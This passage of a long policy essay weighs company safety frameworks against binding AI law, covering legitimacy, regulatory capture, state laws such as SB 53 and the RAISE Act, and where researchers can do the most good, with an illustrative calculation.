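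The liability route has limits. If every developer runs only weak tests, each can cite the others to show that its own were reasonable. Plaintiffs may also use a company's internal rules against it, which discourages companies from writing stricter rules than they need. The framework laws don't make it easier for victims to sue, either. New York's act expressly creates no private right to sue under it, so victims would still need to prove negligence or use some other general law.

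### The claim that company rules keep law away

Unlike Christiano, some critics predicted that company policies would make legislation less likely. Akash Wasil feared that policymakers would come away with "a misleadingly positive impression" of responsible scaling policies. A legislator who hears that developers have promised to stop if their models become dangerous may see less need for a bill, and the developers can cite that promise when they lobby against one. Other critics worried that even a law based on company policies would do harm by reassuring the public while developers went on building more powerful models.

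This objection is hard to test because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. Some events fit it. When DNA-synthesis companies began screening orders in 2009, the US government followed with guidance that was also voluntary. In 2026 the White House left AI standards to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But other executives' objections had already stalled its plan for a joint regulator, so the plan might have failed even if the three companies had proposed nothing.

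California's record suggests the opposite. Its legislators cited the companies' frameworks as a reason to pass SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his main complaint was that the bill judged models by their cost and size instead of by how people used them. He did not cite developers' self-restraint as a reason for the veto.

New York's experience suggests that a weak law may do more than a company's promises to displace a strong one. Once California had SB 53, companies could ask other states to match it for consistency. Hochul praised the amended RAISE Act for creating "a unified benchmark" with California, but matching California meant dropping the ban on dangerous releases. The effect was not permanent, since Illinois later added audits that neither California nor New York required.

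Company policies may also have drawn researchers away from campaigning for stricter laws. In the online discussion of the RSP's third version in 2026, one critic estimated that about 60 percent of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into testing models and persuading companies and governments to act on the results. The critic would have preferred telling policymakers directly that AI was advancing too fast and seeking limits on the computing power used for training. Another participant thought the estimate too high, and a defender of the policies had seen almost no political support for such limits. If the defender is right, the policies did little to prevent stricter laws, because those laws would not have passed anyway.

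### Why disclosure became law and pausing did not

By 2026 Hubinger had changed his mind and thought people should expect less from company policies. He wrote in the same discussion that their value had depended heavily on governments turning them into regulation, and that this had become extremely unlikely. He saw the third version of the RSP as a move towards transparency instead.

Williams and Freund seem to contradict him. They write that company frameworks "served as a foundation" for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. They don't trace the influence step by step, but legislators' findings in California and New York support the claim. It is weaker for the AI Act, which contains general duties on risk and leaves the framework to the code of practice.

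Both views can be right if they are about different kinds of regulation. Hubinger had hoped for laws with the "then" half of an if-then commitment, under which a developer must stop if its safeguards aren't ready. He presumably did not mean that no law would ever use the companies' frameworks, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act had already been signed when he wrote. In the United States, the duty to publish a framework became law, but a duty to pause did not. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a duty to pause, and Hochul's amendment removed another.

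Cost is part of the explanation. The largest developers were already publishing frameworks, so a law requiring publication changed little for them and mainly burdened the companies that had published less. A duty to pause, by contrast, could cost any of these companies months of sales.

Christiano's first step was also only partly complete. Developers had shown that they could write a framework, assess a model and publish a summary, and legislators copied those procedures. But developers had not found a reliable way to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, as Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds showed. A regulator required to enforce such rules would have faced the same problem, with less access to the models.

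Hubinger's forecast already looks less certain than when he made it. Illinois passed its audit requirement in July, and three federal bills would now let the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Williams and Freund had complained that Anthropic's efforts to win stronger regulation fell short of what its own reasoning required, and Amodei's November principles go much further toward meeting that complaint. But none of the federal bills has passed, and the incidents of 2026 probably won them more support than any company's framework did. If one passes, the officials who enforce it will still need tests that can justify stopping a release, and they will probably start with the tests developers already use.

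## Legitimacy and regulatory capture

Suppose Congress passes a law that lets officials block dangerous models, and the officials adopt one developer's tests because nobody has better ones. That would show that the developer can write good rules, but not that it has the right to decide how much danger other people should live with. Similarly, a surgeon may know far better than a patient whether an operation is worth the risk, but the patient still decides whether to have it.

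Political philosophers call this right legitimacy. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. He thinks AI has given some private companies a great deal of it. He argues that this power would be in tension with individual freedom, people's standing as equals and a society's ability to govern itself, even if the companies used it for good ends. He therefore thinks those who hold such power need proper authority and fair procedures as well as good aims.

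Some writers use the word differently. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes legitimacy as the widespread belief that those in power exercise that power rightfully. But a developer could win that belief through good publicity without deserving it, so the argument against companies' own rules depends on Lazar's sense of the word.

### Who may accept a risk for other people

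That argument has three premises:

1. People exposed to a serious risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it.
2. Frontier AI exposes many people to such a risk who neither own the developers nor buy from them.
3. A company answers mainly to its owners and customers.

If all three are true, a developer's own rules can't settle whether the risk is acceptable, however good they are.

Companies routinely impose risks on strangers, but everyone can have a say in those risks through legislators. Airlines, for example, fly over houses without asking the residents to vote, but legislators make the rules for aviation and can tighten them after a crash.

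This arrangement works less well for the worst risks from AI, partly because of their size. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Many people think the chance is far lower, but no plane crash could cause a comparable loss. Such a disaster would also be permanent, so legislators couldn't learn from it and courts couldn't compensate the victims. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can stop it in time. Most of those at risk also never agreed to it. Unlike airline passengers, who choose to fly, people who have never used a chatbot could die in a pandemic that a chatbot helped a terrorist to start.

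Having a say can't mean having a veto, because a single objector could then stop any project. Having a say also doesn't guarantee stricter rules, since people who hope AI will cure their illness might vote to accept more risk than a cautious developer would. Anyone who thinks frontier models are about as dangerous as ordinary software will see no need for special arrangements.

Companies answer to more people than their owners and customers. Courts can hold them liable, staff can resign, and Anthropic has a trust that elects some of its directors. But the public can't choose or remove the trustees. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) makes a similar criticism of the 79-page constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. He praises the document's seriousness but denies that publishing it makes Anthropic accountable to the people the company affects.

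A developer can consult the public, as Anthropic did in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, it asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment. Such consultation lets people express their views, but the company still decides whom to ask and whether to use the answers.

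### Whether governments have a better claim

Abiri wants public institutions to decide, and cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. In February 2026 the department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri writes that whether AI should identify bombing targets shouldn't depend on the moral fortitude of one chief executive.

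The department in his example acts for an elected president, and it wanted fewer limits than the company did. Abiri could answer that legislatures and treaties should settle the question, not a department negotiating a contract. But anyone who objects to company rules because nobody voted for them has to accept that voters' representatives may choose worse ones.

Elected governments can also avoid accountability. Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those in power are governing them legitimately. The Commerce Department never published the order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, so Americans can't easily tell whether it was legitimate.

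People in other countries have even less say. Only about 4 percent of the world's population lives in the United States, but a pandemic that began with an American model could kill people anywhere. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States and its allies could develop frontier AI in a joint public-private project. He thinks this could be more legitimate than a project run by a large technology company or a single state. A joint project would represent more of the people at risk, though still a minority.

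Governments therefore have a better, though incomplete, claim than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer still need not wait for them before adopting the testing rule, because extra tests normally expose nobody to more danger and so require no public mandate. It does need a mandate to decide that a model has passed and that the remaining risk is small enough for everyone else to bear.

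### How companies influence governments

A legislature has a weaker claim to make the rules if companies have in effect chosen them. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or a rule comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms ask for strict rules that keep newcomers out. Later researchers also count weak rules, exemptions and poor enforcement as forms of capture.

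In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call an outcome capture only if the policy goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. By this definition, it isn't capture when a company persuades officials to adopt a good rule, or when officials write a bad rule without industry influence.

Most lobbying takes place in private, so the researchers relied on interviews. In January and February 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and other organisations, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who was working for a company developing general-purpose models at the time. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table lists the six that interviewees mentioned most often.

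| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer discussion towards some problems and solutions and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations lobby officials, including at private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies shape research that policymakers later rely on |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold information or release it selectively |
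| Status | 7 | Policymakers defer to prominent executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence journalists, for example by paying for content or hosting events |

Interviewees worried that developers were setting the agenda with their own safety policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments of 2023. Christiano had seen this as an advantage, because legislators could start from what companies already did. But legislators who start from existing practices may never consider rules that no company has tried.

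Most interviewees didn't think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The majority feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three said developers hadn't yet made their products a commercial success, so they weren't yet trying to keep rivals out. That reason has become much weaker since 2024.

The counts record how many interviews raised a channel and don't measure its effect on policy. The sample was also small and selected partly for convenience. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behaviour in 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of 27 mechanisms. They often found governments helping, for example by repeating the industry's arguments. But they had selected 25 of the articles for being about capture. Each article had two readers, who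 agreed completely on only 21 articles before discussing their choices. The researchers don't claim to have measured how much capture there is or what causes it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. The study examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. The study couldn't cover what companies tell officials in private, and it didn't test which comments changed a rule.

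*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central regulator would face pressure from AI developers and also from groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. A testing agency might then delay a safe model because the model competes with an influential profession.

### How companies influence researchers

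Policymakers often turn to researchers to check what developers tell them, but many of those researchers depend on developers for jobs, money or access to models. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and said a large percentage had.

A developer can influence a research field without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose ten researchers favour binding law and ten favour company policies, and a developer funds six of the second group. Those six can hire assistants, pay for computing power and publish more. A legislator who reads the literature would see far more support for company policies than for binding law, even though all twenty researchers wrote what they believed. Wei and colleagues report that companies do support people who already agree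 with them.

To find out whether the proposed tests work, a researcher has to run them on a frontier model, perhaps before its release. If the developer can withdraw access, the researcher has a reason to soften a critical report. A contract could protect the right to publish, but the developer could still refuse to renew it. A law that gave qualified researchers access would take this decision away from the developer.

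Funding ties have become part of the dispute over outside evaluators. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan column, adds that the Anthropic investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also finance groups that campaign for AI safety. Hot Air goes further and claims that Anthropic and people close to it control the institutions that would carry out AI regulation.

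Shared donors and friendships don't prove that a developer controls an evaluator, and METR's mixed review of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports doesn't show whether such ties affected METR's judgment. Officials could avoid the question by choosing evaluators without these ties, but most people with the necessary skills have worked with a developer or taken money from someone who invested in one.

Researchers working on either government or company policy can have conflicts of interest. Someone at Anthropic who recommends company policies has an obvious interest, but a campaigner for federal law may also depend on a donor who owns Anthropic shares. Readers need to know about such interests, but they still have to judge the arguments on their merits.

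### The dispute over developers that ask for regulation

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking capture in Stigler's sense, describing its strategy as "regulatory capture" based on "fear-mongering" and saying it threatened start-ups. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which strongly takes his side, also quotes his August 2026 objection to Demis Hassabis's plan for a testing body. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Vice President JD Vance said AI companies' requests for regulation seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

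The argument about start-ups depends on fixed costs. If a law required a yearly audit costing $5 million, a developer with revenues of $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent of them on the audit, while a start-up with revenues of $20 million would spend a quarter. The large developer might gain from the law if the start-up closed. Mark Zuckerberg conceded in 2018 that new rules are easier for a company like Facebook to follow than for a smaller one, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026).

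Economists call this raising rivals' costs. R Street, a free-market think tank, combines it with the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". The name comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and which let bootleggers profit from illegal sales. On this view, sincere safety campaigners can make a rule respectable while large developers shape it for their own benefit.

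Supporters of regulation reply that a threshold can exempt small developers, as the revenue thresholds in state laws do. The start-up in the example would then pay nothing. Belfield prefers a threshold based on computing power. He argues that it would cover only a few companies, which train frontier models once or twice a year and could easily afford the compliance costs.

The Townhall column claims that a federal approval process based on model size would favour Anthropic because start-ups wouldn't reach the threshold. That would be true if only large developers could get approval. But if the duties apply only above the threshold, start-ups would be exempt.

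Thresholds address the concern about start-ups fairly well, but they don't protect large challengers. The column names Meta, which publishes models that anyone can download, as the competitor with the most to lose. Meta can afford any audit, but it might be unable to comply with a rule requiring developers to withdraw a dangerous model after release. Such a rule might still be justified, because nobody can recall a downloaded model, but Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit from it. The approval queues Sacks complains about would delay large developers too, so they are more a reason to give the agency enough staff and a deadline than evidence of capture.

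Other critics suspect developers of wanting rules that are too weak. The L.A. Times opinion column *Of course the government should regulate AI* argues that the industry accepts only regulation it has designed. OpenAI's plan from June 2026 would make the government's small testing centre the main US authority on AI, and nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium run by the centre's parent agency. The columnist compares this with what happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried wanted an underfunded agency, rather than a stricter one, to regulate his industry.

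A law that required long reports but no difficult tests could deserve both criticisms, because it would burden small companies and do little for safety.

### Telling a sincere request from a self-serving one

A developer's request for a rule is more credible if the rule would burden the developer at least as much as its rivals. For example, a mandatory wait before new models can help with research would most burden the company furthest ahead in automating research. A request for rules that the developer already follows and its rivals don't is less credible, because the developer would gain an advantage without having to change anything.

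It also helps to know whether the developer acted before any law required it to. In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, since they led the field and needed nobody's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his warning that "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" if they didn't. TechRadar pointed out that month that none of the companies had named a model it would delay. Anthropic's postponement of training in November partly meets this challenge. But a company that refused to slow down alone wouldn't necessarily be acting in bad faith, because it might sincerely want a rule that also stopped its rivals from overtaking it.

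What developers tell legislators in private may reveal more than their essays. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Anthropic's leaked draft bill gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a company's private and public positions. Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state laws on AI safety only if it passed a very strong federal standard. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi thought the draft fell well short of that standard. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws.

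Outsiders can also check Anthropic's sincerity against Amodei's November principles. If the company is sincere, its lobbyists should push for the power to block models and oppose amendments that weaken that power, even when Anthropic has its own model awaiting approval. They should also defend developers' liability for harm. The Townhall column criticized Amodei's September essay for not mentioning product liability, which could cost Anthropic far more than an audit because it grows with the harm a product causes. His November plan would preserve liability, so Anthropic would contradict that plan if it later asked for immunity.

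A developer's motives for supporting a rule don't settle whether the rule is good. In the example of Alder and Birch, a law that makes both developers careful benefits Alder and everyone else. Similarly, DuPont, the largest producer of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits on them in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol still protected the ozone layer. A sincere developer may also propose a bad rule, perhaps because it overestimates its own tests.

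Wei and colleagues point out that accusations of capture can also be self-serving. They give the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example, and Sacks is himself a technology investor. Legislators can learn more by asking what a proposed rule would prevent, who would pay for it and whether a competent newcomer could comply.

### What capture implies for each kind of policy

Regulatory capture weakens the case for relying on government. A captured agency could do more damage than a careless company, because it could approve dangerous models while keeping safer competitors off the market. If Congress also blocked stricter state laws, state legislatures could not correct the agency's mistakes.

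The risk of regulatory capture is no reason to leave the rules to developers. A developer writes its own company policy, so it doesn't need to lobby anyone to get one that suits it. To get a weak law, it usually has to persuade several legislatures, and its opponents can read the bill, campaign against it and vote against the legislators who support it. Wei and colleagues warn that industry can also influence private standards bodies and auditors, in much the same ways.

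The details of the testing rule therefore matter as much as whether a government adopts it. An agency could charge all large developers a fee, as New York does to fund its new office, and use the money to hire evaluators itself, so that developers don't choose and pay their own. It could also publish its reasons for approving a model, with security details removed, so that people outside the industry could challenge the decision. Wei and colleagues recommend non-industry research funding and more technical expertise in government, so that officials depend less on the companies they regulate.

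## How researchers decide whom to address

Someone could accept every argument for binding law and still choose to work on companies' own rules. The number of people already working on each approach affects where one more person can do the most good, even though it doesn't affect who should govern AI. If hundreds of people are lobbying for a testing law and nobody has offered developers a usable test, the next researcher might achieve more by designing one. If hundreds were designing tests and nobody was lobbying, the same researcher might achieve more by talking to legislators.

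### Which work is neglected

Work is neglected if few people do it relative to its importance. The first few people can choose the most useful tasks, so one more person usually adds more to neglected work than to a crowded field.

In 2021 two researchers on AI risk, Seth Baum and Jonas Schuett, argued that people concerned with AI's long-term effects had neglected corporate governance, which they defined widely enough to include government regulation of companies. A 2020 survey had found 72 active projects working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Companies ran 45 of them and governments ran three. Baum and Schuett looked for signs that researchers were giving those companies matching attention, and found few:

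- The research literature contained only a small amount of work on corporate governance and advanced AI, and nothing fundamental on the main questions.
- On an online forum where many people in the field discuss priorities, a search for "corporate governance" and AI returned six posts, three of them about Baum and Schuett's own work. A search for "public policy" and AI returned 45.
- Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, had made various grants on public policy but none focused on corporate governance.

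Baum and Schuett admitted that such searches prove little. Theirs missed a post about Leung's talk, for example, because the post used different words. Developers' staff also did relevant work they never published. And a subject may attract few people because progress on it is hard, which would be a reason to avoid it.

The evidence is also out of date, since no developer had a frontier safety framework in 2021 and twelve companies have one now. In 2026 the critic estimated that evaluations and company commitments had taken about 60 percent of the field's talent and money, but this was only an impression, and one participant in that discussion replied that it left out a lot of research on making models safer. A member of METR's staff said only two or three of its current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another participant recognised about half the names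 on the staff list as people who had been in the field for four to eight years, so they disagreed partly about whom to count.

Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how many people work on company policy, because the same evaluations also inform governments. But it is no longer plausible that the whole subject is neglected. The researcher with a testing rule would learn more by asking which tasks are neglected. If dozens of people are designing tests for hacking ability and hardly anyone is working out how an outsider could confirm that a developer ran them, the second task is the better choice.

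### The argument from time

Some researchers work on company policy because they expect very capable AI soon. A developer can adopt a testing rule much faster than a legislature can, and a rule can't prevent harm that the first dangerous models cause before it takes effect.

In 2022, Siméon Campos, who later founded SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, compared a world in which AGI arrives before 2030 with one in which it arrives later. In the early case, he was 85 percent confident that AGI would be built by an organisation already trying to build it. He counted fewer than 15 of these, so campaigners could hope to reach most of the people who mattered. He was also 70 percent confident that national governments' policies would not have strong positive effects in time, because politicians would wait until voters cared.

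The table lists the work Campos thought each case favoured. His percentages show how confident he was that the work is more promising in that case than in the other, not how likely it is to succeed.

| If AGI arrives | Work that becomes more promising | Campos's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | Promoting a security mindset in the companies already developing AI | 85% |
| Before 2030 | Recruiting senior researchers and highly motivated young people | 80% |
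| Before 2030 | Being wary of plans that need many parties to coordinate | 80% |
| Before 2030 | Corporate governance | 75% |
| Before 2030 | Avoiding publicity about AGI risk among the general public | 60% |
| After 2030 | Building up the wider community of people who work on these problems | 90% |
| After 2030 | Building an AI safety community in China | 80% |
| After 2030 | Coordinating with national governments | 65% |

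One reader objected to planning around a single date because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Moving a best guess by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points, which is rarely enough to change a plan. Campos agreed that large funders should prepare for the whole range of dates, but thought individuals and small organisations could not.

Another reader disputed the idea that companies would act in time. The reader argued that companies adopt costly rules because a powerful state makes the rules a condition of selling in its market, or threatens fines and prison, not because campaigners "asked them nicely". The reader thought start-ups were the least likely to volunteer, since many survive by cutting corners. Campos accepted that smaller companies could become a worry. He added that he didn't want everyone to abandon national policy, but thought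 too many people were working on it and too few on companies.

Developers have since made real sacrifices that no law required, most clearly when they delayed training in 2026. But by then the US government had already forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, so the developers were under some state pressure too.

Campos's forecast about governments has held up fairly well by his own standard, which was rules strong enough to make developers isolate their best models during training or pass set tests before continuing. The American state laws don't go that far, although the EU code of practice comes closer. But a third reader predicted that governments would step in once any company got near advanced AI, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed that officials can do so within a day if they already have the legal power. Someone who expects AGI soon could therefore propose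 the testing rule to those officials, who don't need to wait for a new statute.

Researchers writing more recently give government a larger role even when time is short. Another researcher has sorted the work by how soon it can have an effect, and puts policy work inside developers among the kinds that can matter very soon. The same researcher considers US government policy useful on nearly every timescale, but thinks Chinese domestic policy, the policies of middle-sized powers and recruiting newcomers take longer to have an effect.

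Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, questions whether people should concentrate on the near future. Forethought compares a world in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 with one in which this happens by the end of 2035. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more in the slower case, mainly because a rushed transition makes it more likely that a few people end up with most of the power. To do as much good as reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the slower case, a researcher would have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the faster one.

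Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately would manage this. It doubts that funders would, because large sums are easier to spend well over several years. It advises the first group, which includes policymakers, to focus on short timelines, so expecting AI soon is not by itself a reason to leave government for a developer.

Some slow work can't wait until the quick work is done. A state legislator whom donors support today might be a senator by 2035, and donors who wait until 2034 can't make up for the lost years by spending more. Other slow work might be able to wait, if there is still time for it later.

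### Karnofsky's case for working through developers

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Holden Karnofsky describes three ways in which a safety-minded frontier developer can reduce risks beyond its own models:

- It can make safeguards cheap and practical enough for other developers to copy.
- It can compete on responsibility. If a careful company finds it easier to recruit good people, its rivals have a reason to become more careful too.
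- It can inform the world about how its models behave in tests and in ordinary use. This helps even if no rival changes anything.

A company is in a much better position to do all this if it has some of the most capable or popular models. But outsiders can help with the first of these, because somebody has to work out which cheap measures to ask for.

Karnofsky compares this with campaigns for farm animals that Open Philanthropy funded while he worked there. Many campaigners had been trying to persuade people to become vegan or hoping for a ban on factory farming. Others asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to sell only eggs from cage-free hens. A company might agree after ten protesters turned up, because it disliked the publicity and the change was cheap. Once a few had agreed, others followed. Karnofsky estimates that companies kept about half of their promises, perhaps more,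 and considers the cage-free campaigns Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. He says a law would have achieved more, but companies were far easier to change.

He warns that the method works only for cheap measures, and that it aims to improve a bad situation rather than make it good. This limits its use for AI, because a pause of several months is not cheap, though a few days of tests before each release may be about as affordable as cage-free eggs.

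Karnofsky acknowledges that he is not a neutral judge of this strategy. He works at Anthropic, is married to its president and co-founder, and has a large financial stake in its success. He says these ties made the job an easier choice, because a nonprofit's main advantage is independence and nobody would have considered him independent wherever he worked. He doesn't think everyone concerned about AI should join Anthropic, or that people can do good safety work only there.

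He also advises against trusting a developer because of any single promise. The people who made a promise may later decide it was a mistake, and anyone who treats a responsible scaling policy as "an ironclad commitment" is likely to be disappointed. He said this seven months before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. He suggests either comparing many of a company's decisions with those of its competitors or not trusting any AI company. A researcher who trusts none of them can still propose the testing rule to developers, but should include outside checks from the start.

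### AI welfare: a case of addressing companies first

In November 2024, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a report on whether AI systems might have interests of their own. They argued that there was a realistic possibility that some systems would soon be conscious or "robustly agentic" (roughly, able to pursue their own goals flexibly), and that either trait might be enough for the systems' treatment to matter morally. Although they did not claim that any existing system was conscious, they concluded that AI companies had a responsibility to start preparing.

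The report said that other bodies had responsibilities too, but its three recommendations were steps that a company could take without waiting for anyone:

- acknowledge that AI welfare is an important and difficult issue, and make sure that language models' answers do the same;
- start assessing systems for signs of consciousness and robust agency;
- prepare policies for treating systems with an appropriate level of moral concern.

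None of these steps requires deciding whether a machine can be conscious, and none would cost a large developer much. A legislature would have been harder to persuade. Earlier that year, Utah had passed a law barring its government from recognising AI as a legal person.

Anthropic later did much of what the report asked. It had hired one of the co-authors, Kyle Fish, shortly before publication. In April 2025 it announced a research programme on model welfare, and in May it published a welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 alongside the model. In August it gave some models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. In November it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. A year later it banned needless cruelty towards its models.

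This apparent success for addressing companies first came at a company that was already sympathetic. Anthropic had supported an early project on which the report was based, so the report may have strengthened plans that the company would have made anyway. Anthropic also remains free to drop the policies it adopted. Other developers did much less. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued in August 2025 that work on AI welfare was premature and dangerous, and that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious.

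### The case for more advocacy to governments

Jason Green-Lowe makes the opposing case in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series of posts. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that drafted a model law on AI safety and promoted it to Congress. He has an interest too, since most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund the group, and he says the first post was partly a fundraiser.

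Green-Lowe thinks that executives are tempted to release models too early because they get a larger share of the profit than of the harm. Better research won't remove that temptation, so somebody has to persuade politicians to change the incentives, for instance by requiring audits or insurance or by making developers liable. He describes the value of the field's work as roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy, so even a good idea has almost no value if nobody presents it to the people who could enact it.

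He then counted the people doing each kind of work on US AI governance, using job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Some researchers also talk to politicians, but the ratio was still almost three to one after he allowed for this. He compares the field to a building site with five surveyors and one carpenter, where surveying is useful but the site needs a second carpenter and would gain almost nothing from a sixth surveyor.

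Green-Lowe chose not to publish his list of names and judged many of them quickly, so the ratio is only approximate. It also compares research with advocacy, not companies with governments. Advocacy in the ordinary sense includes persuading a developer to adopt a test, but not writing a paper on legislation that no legislator reads. The ratio is a reason to talk to decision-makers, and he prefers those in government because of his argument about incentives.

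He also rejects waiting until the field is better prepared, because people learn to lobby mainly by doing it. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, so any serious bill will face opposition whenever it is introduced.

A more recent essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, takes this further. Its writer heads CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount his view accordingly. He argues that competition keeps developers from following many good practices they already know, so somebody has to enforce them. But few policymakers have heard the case for doing so. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Of the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance,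 32 discussed biological risks and only one mentioned an AI takeover.

The essay also gives a reason to be careful with neglectedness. In research, a second person who makes the same discovery adds little. Politicians, though, rarely change their minds after one conversation, and they take a concern more seriously when they hear it from several independent people. The tenth advocate with the same message may therefore be more useful than the second. Funders who turn down a group because another already works with the same institution may be mistaken.

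To show what political will might achieve, the same essay reports estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if things continue roughly as they are, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures, and at about 7 percent with a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown. He has since estimated a smaller reduction. A researcher can't use these figures to judge how much one more advocate would do, because they compare two entire scenarios and one person has very little chance of bringing about such an agreement.

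Political attention has also grown since the essay appeared in mid-2026, to judge by November's exit poll. Legislators may now be more willing to listen, but more people will probably want to talk to them.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose the researcher can spend the next year either proposing the testing rule to developers or campaigning for a law. To compare the options, the researcher can multiply three figures for each: the chance that the year's work gets the rule adopted, the share of frontier developers the rule covers, and the chance that those developers follow it. The product is the share of frontier developers that the researcher can expect to follow the rule because of that year's work.

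Suppose the company rule has a 30 percent chance of adoption and a 50 percent chance of being kept, and covers a quarter of developers. That gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0375. The law has only a 3 percent chance of adoption, but is 80 percent likely to be kept and covers 90 percent of developers, which gives 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0216. The company rule scores higher because it is ten times as likely to be adopted, which outweighs its lower chance of being kept and its narrower coverage.

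If the chance that developers keep the company rule falls to 0.2, the result is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.015, and the law is the better choice. The two options are equal at a chance of about 0.29. The realistic figure depends mostly on how much the rule burdens developers. Karnofsky's estimate for cage-free promises would support 0.5 for a test that adds little burden. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause suggests a lower figure for any rule that could stop a developer from competing.

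The next table keeps the lower figure of 0.2 and adds delay and the effect of company rules on legislation.

| Assumption | Company rule | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Neither complication | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| The law has a 40 percent chance of coming too late | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| As above, and a company rule creates an extra 10 percent chance of a law | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| As above, but a company rule instead ends someone else's 3 percent chance of getting the law | 0.011 | 0.013 |

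If the law has a 40 percent chance of coming too late, its expected value falls to 60 percent of what it was, and the company rule, which takes effect almost at once, again has the higher value. This argument from time doesn't require anyone to be sure that AGI is close, since with these figures a 31 percent chance that the law would come too late is enough to put the company rule ahead.

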